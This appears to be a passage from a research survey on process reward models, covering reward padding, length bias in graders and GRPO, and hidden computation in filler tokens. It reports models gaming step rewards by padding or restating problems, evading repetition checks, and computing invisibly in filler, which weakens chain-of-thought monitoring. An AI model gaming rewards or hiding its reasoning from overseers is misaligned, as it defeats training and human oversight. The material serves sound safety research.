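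That requirement has to come from something else, most obviously a check on the final answer. When Cheng and colleagues added one for a tenth of the training problems, the failure went away and the model's average score rose to 53.3%. That was five points higher than a model trained on correct answers alone, but nearly all of the lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the two models averaged 46.0% and 45.3%. The answer checks clearly made training more stable, but there is only weak evidence that combining them with step grading improves reasoning.

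Answer checks didn't always prevent padding, either. In a run on another model with the step rewards doubled, long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Giving such solutions no reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition measure didn't detect.

Training has also failed in the opposite direction, with the model writing too few steps. Methods of this kind usually compare a trace's reward with a baseline from the model's other attempts. When Cheng and colleagues computed that baseline per step, it disadvantaged traces with many steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step, which leaves a process grader with only one step to grade.

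### Rewarding progress

A progress reward builds the requirement to do work into the step grade itself. Let V₀ be the estimated chance of a correct answer before the model has written anything, and Vₜ the chance after step t. The reward for step t is

rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Over a trace of T steps, the rewards add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the invented rollout figures for the pens trace, the chance starts at 80% and ends at 100%. The total is therefore 20 points whether the model writes two steps or six. A step that leaves V unchanged earns nothing. A detour that takes the chance down to 60% and back up to 80% also earns nothing overall, and an answer of "Thank you" loses all 80 points.

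This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply it to reasoning traces. Start with a reward R that comes only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that measures how promising each state is, where a state is the question plus the steps so far. The shaped reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

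R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor. If Φ is the chance of success and γ is 1, the added part is exactly the progress reward. The 1999 result is that whatever behaviour is best under R′ is also best under R, so shaping can speed up learning without changing what the model should learn.

With γ at 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so shaping changes a trace's total reward by the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The start is the same for every attempt at a question. If the potential is also the same at every end, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt and can't change their order. But if a model estimates the final potential, that estimate can differ between attempts, and text that makes the model overconfident would earn a reward. The guarantee therefore depends on how shaping handles the last step.

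With γ below 1, later rewards count for less. If Φ is the chance of success at every step, including the last, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀV_T − V₀, which shrinks as the trace gets longer. For a pens trace that ends at 100%, with γ at 0.99, the total is 0.180 for two steps and 0.141 for six. Discounting therefore slightly penalizes every extra step, whether or not it is useful.

The discount must also appear inside the shaping formula. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a developer rewards each step with the plain difference V(after) − V(before), while the training method discounts later rewards. A step that raises the chance from 60% to 80% earns 0.20. If the next step lowers it back to 60%, the loss counts for only 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, so the model gains 0.02 from two steps that leave the chance unchanged. If the formula is γV(after) − V(before) instead, the model loses 0.114 over the same two steps.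 Zhang and colleagues set γ to 1, which makes the two formulas identical.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) added a progress reward to the usual reward for correct answers. The progress reward measures how much a step changes the chance of success, which depends on the model that continues the trace, called the prover. They show that if the prover is the same as the model in training, the progress reward leads to the same updates as the outcome reward alone. A very strong prover is no better, because it can reach the answer from almost anywhere, so few steps change its chances.

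One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 0.2 to 0.4. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.59 to 0.87, so the step's reward is 0.28. With K = 32, the chance was already above 0.999 before the step, so the reward is less than 0.001. In tests where the reward guided a search through possible steps, K = 4 worked best of the values tested.

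In reinforcement learning on Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, adding the progress reward improved accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone and made training about six times as sample-efficient. Gao and colleagues got a much smaller benefit from clip and delta, but they used different models and baselines, so the two results aren't a direct comparison of the rules.

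Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step, instead of the change in it. In several runs, the model ended up opening its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then restating the question. Step 1 of the pens trace is the same kind of restatement. It would earn 0.80 under the absolute reward, but nothing under the progress reward unless it made the prover more likely to succeed. In one published example, the model restated a question about choosing 4 people from 25, wrote down the right formula, and then answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

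This experiment addresses padding more directly than the others do. The restatement is correct and harmless, so a grader would have every reason to accept it, but the model wrote it because it earned reward. The two rewards differed only in whether a step had to improve the position or just leave it in a good state.

### Progress on a logarithmic scale

Zhang and colleagues combine the progress reward with the product. They train a model to estimate h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was sound until then. The chance that it is still sound after step t is the product

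S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With log S(t) as the potential, the reward for step t is log S(t) − log S(t−1), which simplifies to log(1 − h(t)) and is never above zero. A harmless remark with a 1% risk of going wrong (h(t) = 0.01) receives about −0.01, while a fatal error receives a large negative reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, with an ordinary PRM, and with PQM, a method that teaches a grader to rank steps against each other. None of these runs used answer checks. They measured padding as the share of two-word or three-word sequences in a response that were repeats, whichever was larger. Under the ordinary PRM and PQM, this repeat score climbed almost to its maximum of 1, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. One published response starts sensibly on a problem about how many residents of a town own garden spades and other items, then begins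 repeating an unrelated sentence about the maximum and minimum of a function.

The logarithmic reward avoided this. The model trained with it scored 77.8% on a 500-problem set from MATH, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 72.0% for PQM. It also used phrases such as "let's check" more often as training went on, while its accuracy improved. So a small penalty on every step did not stop the model from checking its work, at least in this experiment.

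Taking logarithms is not enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues applied a logarithm to the scores of the ordinary PRM and PQM, responses shrank drastically instead of growing, and accuracy on the same set was 71.4% in both cases. Rewards that are never positive carry this risk because a very short trace accumulates the least penalty. Their own version may have avoided the problem because they trained S to be low for any trace that ends in a wrong answer, which would give an empty response a large penalty.

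Their last variant is harder to explain. It kept their estimates of h(t) but gave each step a reward of 1 − h(t), without the logarithm. Those rewards are positive, so summing them should favor longer responses, yet the responses got shorter here too.

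## Why do graders and training methods favour longer reasoning?

Length bias, like adding up step scores, can make a model write too much. It is the tendency of a grader or training method to favour an answer because of its length. Reward models and AI judges can pick it up from human preferences, and a PRM can score a wordy step above a short one with the same meaning. Even if every reward is right, the formula that turns rewards into training updates can punish long wrong answers too lightly.

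### Graders of whole answers

Researchers first studied length bias in chat models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model trains on the reward model's scores. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain remained within the groups, compared with 53% on technical questions.

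They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Those judges may favour length too, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time.

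The preference for longer reasoning comes partly from the data. In the test set used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that only counted words would be right 58% of the time. Rubrics can have a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that check whether an answer contains something. Longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria, while length made no difference to criteria that check whether something is absent.

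Some recent reward models have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school-level mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A grader without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it sees.

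Answer length affected the judgments of all five graders. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, was no better than guessing when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer graders did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A grader can reasonably mark down a 477-word answer to a simple question, but it should still rank that answer above a wrong one.

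Fein and colleagues used the same method to reduce the bias in both directions. They averaged a reward model's internal states over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that component from the internal states before the model computed its score. Length bias was measurable in this test, but removing it only raised the five reward models' average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when they chose among 64 answers per question.

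### The same step in more words

To test whether wordiness alone raises a PRM's score, Zheng and colleagues, who developed the CoLD method, lengthened every step of existing solutions without changing its meaning. They either duplicated the step or had a language model reword it at greater length, keeping any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 reworded sentences, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The same PRM tended to score the longer versions higher.

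They describe this as two causal paths from a step to its score, one through its correctness and one through its length. The ideal correction would subtract the score of a step with the same length but no meaningful content. Since no such step exists, CoLD estimates that part of the score:

r* = r × s − c × s − α × ℓ

r is the PRM's score, ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and α sets the size of a simple length penalty. The bias estimator, a second and much smaller model, supplies s, a number between 0 and 1 that should reflect length and wordy style. The constant c controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract.

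As an invented example, suppose the PRM gives the 20-token step "12 / 3 = 4, so there are 4 groups" a score of 0.90 and a 60-token version 0.94. The estimator gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With c at 1.1 and α at 0.0001, the short version gets −0.102 and the long one −0.134, so the short one now ranks higher. Only the ranking matters, so negative scores are fine.

The choice of c matters because the first two terms equal (r − c) × s, so a larger s lowers the result only if r is below c. With c at 0.7, the same example gives 0.098 for the short version and 0.186 for the long one, which makes the bias worse. Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.1 in general, but 0.7 gave the best accuracy on solutions from one of their models.

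Joint training gives the PRM and the estimator different roles. One part of the training loss penalises the PRM when its scores correlate with step length, and another rewards the estimator when its output correlates with length. A third part requires r × s to predict the correctness labels, so that the PRM can't remove the correlation by ignoring the step's content. To keep the estimator from learning to judge correctness, the method randomly shifts the tokens in its input, which changes the words but not the length.

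Zheng and colleagues tested the PRMs by having them choose one of 16 solutions to each problem, graded by the worst step. These are the results for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to 500 MATH problems:

| Grader | Correct | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8% | 556 |
| Length penalty only | 43.2% or 44.8% (the paper gives both) | 495 |
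| Bias estimator only | 44.8% | 525 |
| Penalty and estimator, PRM unchanged | 48.0% | 370 |
| Joint training, no length penalty | 48.2% | 495 |
| Full CoLD | 49.2% | 313 |

The penalty alone made the chosen solutions shorter without making them more accurate. Too strong a penalty also reduced accuracy, which fell to 38.8% when α was raised to 0.1 in the full method. The full method also did better than the original PRM with stronger models, raising accuracy from 85.2% to 90.4% on solutions by Qwen3-Next-80B. But adding the penalty and estimator to another PRM, EurusPRM, lowered its accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0% on one set of solutions.

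The drop in length is less impressive than it looks, because each set of 16 contained eight original solutions and a lengthened copy of each. A grader could shorten its choices a lot just by picking originals over their copies. Swapping a copy for its original wouldn't change accuracy, so the accuracy gain must come from choosing different solutions. Presumably the original PRM sometimes ranked a wordy wrong solution above a concise correct one.

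PRMs can also be too generous, regardless of wordiness, when most steps in their training data are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. Graders trained on such data pass too many flawed steps, and the errors can build up in a long trace.

A general-purpose language model may instead grade steps too strictly. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades with the human labels in PRM800K, counting neutral steps as unsound. GPT-5-mini was too strict overall. The gap was widest for calculations and checks, where its pass rates were 14.6 and 11.9 percentage points below the human ones. It also tended to be stricter with later steps. Telling it how its grades differed from the human ones reduced the overall gap from 7.8 points to 0.9, but the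 same feedback could overcorrect a grader that was already well calibrated.

### Dividing by length

Training can introduce a bias even when the grader is fair. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers are right and earn 1, and two are wrong and earn 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

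To see how much each token should count, start with the probability π(o) that the model writes an answer o of L tokens. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(o) = log π(o₁) + log π(o₂) + … + log π(o_L)

where π(oₜ) is the probability of token t given the question and the text so far. The update that raises the expected reward fastest uses the gradient of this sum, multiplied by the advantage A:

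A × [∇ log π(o₁) + ∇ log π(o₂) + … + ∇ log π(o_L)]

GRPO's standard formula divides the sum over an answer's tokens by the answer's length, L. This reduces each token's weight from A, the answer's advantage (its reward relative to other answers to the same question), to A/L. For the same A, the formula therefore penalises each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

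Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected objective, Dr. GRPO. It replaces L with a constant, such as the maximum answer length, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard. With a constant of 1,000, the weights in the example are:

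| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| Right | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

In the last column, length no longer affects the weight. The numbers there are smaller, but this is unimportant because developers can adjust the overall size of updates separately. GRPO trains a model towards shorter answers when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong. Among correct answers, this bias works against padding. If the pens trace took 30 tokens with two steps and 90 with six, each token of the shorter version would be reinforced three times as strongly.

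Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, where dividing by length is harmless because every text sequence fills a window of the same size. They also note that the bias affects both process and outcome rewards.

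To test the correction, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with each formula, rewarding only correct final answers. Answers grew longer as rewards rose under both formulas, but only GRPO kept lengthening them after rewards started to level off. On test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. At least some of the growth in answer length therefore came from the formula, though developers had often taken such growth as a sign that a model was learning to reason more deeply.

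The direction of the bias depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. It considers the effect minor in GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related method. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs succeeded more often, so dividing by length taught the model to list fewer objects.

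Removing the division has drawbacks. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that when every token counts equally, whichever set of answers is longer, right or wrong, dominates the update. If the right answers average 100 tokens and the wrong ones 300, the wrong ones carry three times the weight. Liu and colleagues would not call this imbalance a bias, because it follows from the exact gradient, but it could still make training less stable.

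As a compromise, Huang and colleagues average over tokens separately among right and wrong answers, then weight each average by the number of answers in its group. They compared this with averaging per answer, as GRPO does, and with averaging over all tokens, using two models and two training sets. Their method had the highest final accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those it led by less than 0.3 percentage points. Neither older rule was consistently better than the other.

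Some evidence also suggests that the choice of formula has little effect on accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers only with training on wrong answers only, and found the same accuracy trends when it repeated the comparison with the corrected formula.

### When length is worth something

A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. Very short answers often leave things out, and hard problems need more working than easy ones. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate because longer answers can be more informative. Answers also grew longer under Dr. GRPO while rewards were rising, even though its formula gives no advantage to length.

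*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI judges favour long answers mainly because they contain more information. GPT-4, used as the judge, did not simply reward the number of words. Pasting the same answer three times lowered its win rate against the original to below 50%, and so did filling an answer with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it.

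This doesn't mean PRMs are free of length bias, since they gave higher scores to longer steps in the CoLD test even though the meaning had not changed. Information also isn't always useful. Hu and colleagues measure it by how unpredictable the text is given the question, so "4 is even" adds information even though it doesn't help anyone find the price of 12 pens.

Attempts to remove length bias show that it is hard to separate from quality. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Length may have been a useful sign of quality, or the reward model may have learned little besides length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites another study in which two methods of removing the bias more than doubled the error rate on questions where people preferred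 the longer answer.

A single penalty rate does not suit answers of every length. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then flattened, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. This fits the idea that the first few sentences add needed content and later ones add less. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token would reduce the reward of long answers too much, because their last few hundred tokens had added little to it.

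A simple correlation between length and score can't separate bias from legitimate preference. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.27 between length and reward on a broad benchmark, but it was among the models that scored correct answers lower for being wordy in the controlled test. Longer answers in the benchmark may have been better on average, which would hide the model's penalty for wordiness.

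A better measure of length bias, defined in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), is the difference between a grader's accuracy on pairs where the right answer is longer and its accuracy on pairs where the right answer is shorter. A grader that always picks the longer answer scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, so its bias is 100 points. This measure can still mislead if the two sets differ in some other way, such as difficulty.

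Controlled comparisons avoid that problem by changing either length or content while holding the other fixed. CoLD's lengthened steps and Fein and colleagues' wordy answers add length without changing the content. Hu and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length. In one of their examples, GPT-4 preferred a long answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one. When both answers were long, GPT-4 and the people agreed. To test a training formula, researchers can keep the questions and rewards the same and change only the formula, as Liu and colleagues did.

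The same approach could test how a PRM grades unproductive steps. A researcher could start from steps 2 and 4 of the pens trace and make three versions of equal length: one with a wordier step 2, one with a few idle remarks added and one with a check of the answer added. The researcher would then do the same with a trace that contains a mistake the check exposes. If all three changes raised the grade equally in both traces, the PRM would be responding to length. If it responded to content, it should give the version with the check the highest grade, at least in the trace where the check exposes the mistake.

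## Can a model compute while writing text that says nothing?

A model can do this on some problems. Researchers test for it by forbidding written working and placing filler tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, contain no information about the problem. Several recent models get more answers right with the filler than without it.

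### More room, but no more depth

Most large language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the calculation for one token can use what the layer below produced for earlier tokens. Adding a dot after the question therefore gives the model another set of calculations at every layer. These might look up a fact or work out part of the problem, and the calculations for later tokens can use the results.

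Suppose a model has 60 layers and a researcher adds 100 dots. The model gets 6,000 more layer calculations, but results only move upwards through the layers, so no chain of dependent calculations can be longer than 60. Written working removes that limit. When the model writes "12 / 3 = 4", the 4 from the top layer goes back in at the bottom, and the next pass can build on it. A dot goes back in too, but it is the same dot whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result to the next pass.

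Dots should therefore help most with problems that split into independent parts. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a model could make 161,700 checks, none of which depends on another. Dots are less useful when each step needs the result of the previous one.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) worked out exactly what an idealised transformer can compute when it gets a number of blank tokens polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. In their construction, each blank token handles one way of assigning values to the variables in a logical formula. A formula with three variables, each ranging over 100 positions, would need a million (100³) blank tokens.

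They proved that such transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, can solve it using polynomially many logic gates, some of which take majority votes. Researchers already knew that blank tokens could not take a transformer beyond TC⁰, but not that they were enough for it to solve every problem in the class.

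A model needs more depth to go further. One way to add depth is looping, in which the model runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a token.

| What the model gets | What grows | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tokens | Parallel workspace | Exactly TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens, plus about (log n)ᵈ repeats of a block of layers | Workspace and depth | Exactly TCᵈ, the same kind of circuit with depth growing as (log n)ᵈ |
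| Written intermediate results | Depth, with each new token | Sequential problems outside TC⁰ |

Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is one problem that separates the first two rows. Under standard conjectures, a model can't solve it with blank tokens alone but can if it also uses looping. *Looped Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing padding as extra workspace and looping as extra sequential depth.

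These results do not depend much on the simplified form of attention that Merrill and Sabharwal assumed. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) obtained equivalent results for the softmax attention that real models use, and found that model width made little difference. Numerical precision did matter. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as inputs get longer, blank tokens only take the model to AC⁰, a weaker class whose circuits have no majority gates.

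The theorems show that a transformer with suitable weights exists, but not that ordinary training finds those weights. For several years, experiments suggested that training did not find them.

### From no benefit to some

In the first tests on commercial models, in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning traces with dots and found no benefit, according to the history in *Reading Between the Dots*, by Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks. The next year, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use dots. But the models had to be trained on written solutions to the same task, and those solutions had to split into parallel parts, which fits the theory.

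Sachin Goyal and colleagues tried adding a pause token. Models trained with it throughout pretraining improved on a range of benchmarks, but results were mixed when it was introduced only in fine-tuning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) note in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that the benefit did not carry over to ordinary pretrained models.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent frontier models did better at mathematics when given filler tokens, without being trained to use them. Repeating the question also helped. On questions that required a chain of three facts, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34%. This does not contradict the 2023 result, since Lanham and colleagues tested much weaker models. A higher score does not show what a model does with the extra tokens, which two studies from July 2026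 investigated.

### Inside the dots

Brauer and colleagues worked with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because they could inspect the internal states. Neither model had been through reinforcement learning for written reasoning. Each prompt had five worked examples with filler in them, then a question, more filler and the word "Answer:". These are the accuracies without filler and with it:

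| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Recall two facts and add | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Recall a name and pick a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

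The example in the last row is simplified. Solving it takes a chain of values, 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. Dots helped most on these problems. They could help even if they cannot add depth, because a chain this short fits within 60 layers. DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of these problems in a single pass, and the dots made it more reliable.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task, but scrambled numbers or letters gave about 10 points less. Filler before the question gave no benefit, which is expected if the model uses it to work on the question, because a token can draw only on what precedes it. Gains levelled off as the filler grew longer and shrank when it became very long. Qwen 3 480B, another open-weight model of similar scale, gained only about 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

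Brauer and colleagues then looked at attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, the position that produces the answer gave up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, the question's share at that layer fell to 3–4%, while the dots received 13% when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. The dots also attended to the question, so information seemed to pass from the question to the answer through the dots.

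Attention shows where information could flow but not what it is. To identify the information, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an internal state from an earlier layer to see which token that state makes most likely. In the two-fact task, the first number appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

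In the equations task, the values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler seems to spread one ordinary pass over more positions, which is close to what the theory predicts. This comparison covers only one task, and Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual pattern rather than a quantitative result.

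A value can be readable without affecting the answer, so they also tested for an effect. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored internal results for the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second question. The model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time.

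The same test on the equations moved the donor's answer from 236th to 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but switched to the donor's in only 6%, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it redirected it. For one of the numbers in the two-fact task, the 12 positions where the logit lens had most often found that number accounted for 93% of the effect. The dots held information that influenced the answer, although the model could still read the question directly.

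### Decoding without knowing the answer

An overseer would not know in advance which values to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that needs no labels or training. It applies the logit lens at every dot in the upper half of the layers and subtracts the average over many questions to remove tokens that always score highly. It then sums the scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. A second language model uses only this list to try to identify which numbers or concepts the first model was reasoning about.

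The better of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the hidden values among its top two guesses in 82–94% of cases, depending on the tested model and the task. This range covers only questions that the tested model answered correctly. Without a judge, the values were among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of cases.

The judge made the biggest difference on DeepSeek V3's two-fact additions, where it raised the rate from 35.2% to 82.3%. When Brauer and colleagues removed every token except the numbers, the judge's rate fell to 36.4%, so it had depended on clues such as fragments of element names. When they kept the clues but replaced the right numbers with random ones, its rate fell to 39.2%, so it was mostly choosing between candidates on the list. On the equations, whose meaningless variable names offer no such clues, the decoder found the middle value about 82% of the time with or without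 a judge.

This is encouraging for oversight, because computation that doesn't show in the text may still be detectable in the model's internal states. But the method requires access to those states, and the hidden value in every task could be written as a single word or number. A plan or an intention would be harder to decode. The tests also didn't include a model with any reason to conceal its work.

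### Thirteen models

Baherwani and colleagues compared more models, mostly from the outside. They gave 13 of them ten worked examples and then 1,000 problems of each of two kinds, nested arithmetic with five to seven operations and multiplication of two four-digit numbers. The filler was a count from 1 to 100. These six models show the range of results:

| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
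| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain in the full results, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model often wrote out its working against instructions, in about 90% of its outputs when it had to produce the count itself. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, and the remaining ones may have been to easier problems. With Claude Opus 4.5, they could prevent this by writing the start of the answer themselves. Without this fix, Opus 4.5 wrote out its working in 61% of cases and scored 67.4% on the rest. With it, the score was about 57%. The interface to Opus 4.6 does not allow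 the same fix.

The kind of filler also mattered, and its effect varied by model. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including Fibonacci numbers, colours and the names of US states. Nearly all of them helped Claude Opus 4.5, and counting helped most. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that harmed multiplication most when there were no worked examples helped most when there were five or ten. Filler can evidently change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes. A newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was a list of animals, because it stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs.

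A higher score with filler does not necessarily show that the model used the filler to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from drawing on anything before them, including the question. On multiplication without worked examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with a count as filler, and 60.7% with the count cut off from the question. In that last case the model could not have used the filler tokens to work on the question, so the benefit must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a shift in attention or in the position of the answer.

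The gain in that test was under 4 points, compared with 30 for DeepSeek V3 on equations, and the model and task were different. That result does not undermine the transplants, which showed directly that the contents of the dots affected the answer. Other results from Qwen3-235B also suggest that filler can hold relevant information. When the task was to count the variables in a piece of code, a simple classifier using internal states from the same layer could predict the right answer 70% of the time with animal names as filler and 56% with no filler, compared with 20% by chance. But without a test of this kind, an improvement in accuracy with filler is not enough to show that a model reasoned about the question during the filler.

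Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train this ability into Qwen3-235B. In reinforcement learning on multiplication, the model wrote its own filler and was rewarded for correct answers. Its accuracy without worked examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But the trained model did no better with filler than without it. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with none, a difference within the noise.

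The model was also fine-tuned on filler sequences from Claude Opus 4.5, and it learned to reproduce them but gained nothing from them. That makes sense, because whatever makes the filler useful to Opus happens in its internal states and isn't recorded in the tokens. These failures are mildly reassuring about training on correct answers, though they come from one model that made little use of filler to begin with.

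In some artificial tests, filler also helped models meet a hidden condition alongside their visible task.

### What models can do without writing

Filler tests measure what extra tokens add, while no-CoT ability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. No-CoT ability rose sharply in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it with mathematics problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model spent thinking.

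The tests by Baherwani and colleagues show a similar jump between two earlier OpenAI models. With no filler, GPT-5.2 solved 23.2% of the arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8%. Discarded answers may have affected these scores, as with Opus 4.6, but the gap is very large. GPT-5.5's score also left almost no room for filler to improve it, so a small gain from filler can mean that a model already solves the problems without it.

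OpenAI linked higher no-CoT ability to base models with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the link is consistent and calls on all frontier developers to publish their own figures. The link is a problem for oversight because pretraining consists largely of improving text prediction, so a developer could hardly avoid raising no-CoT ability without giving up some of the capability it wants.

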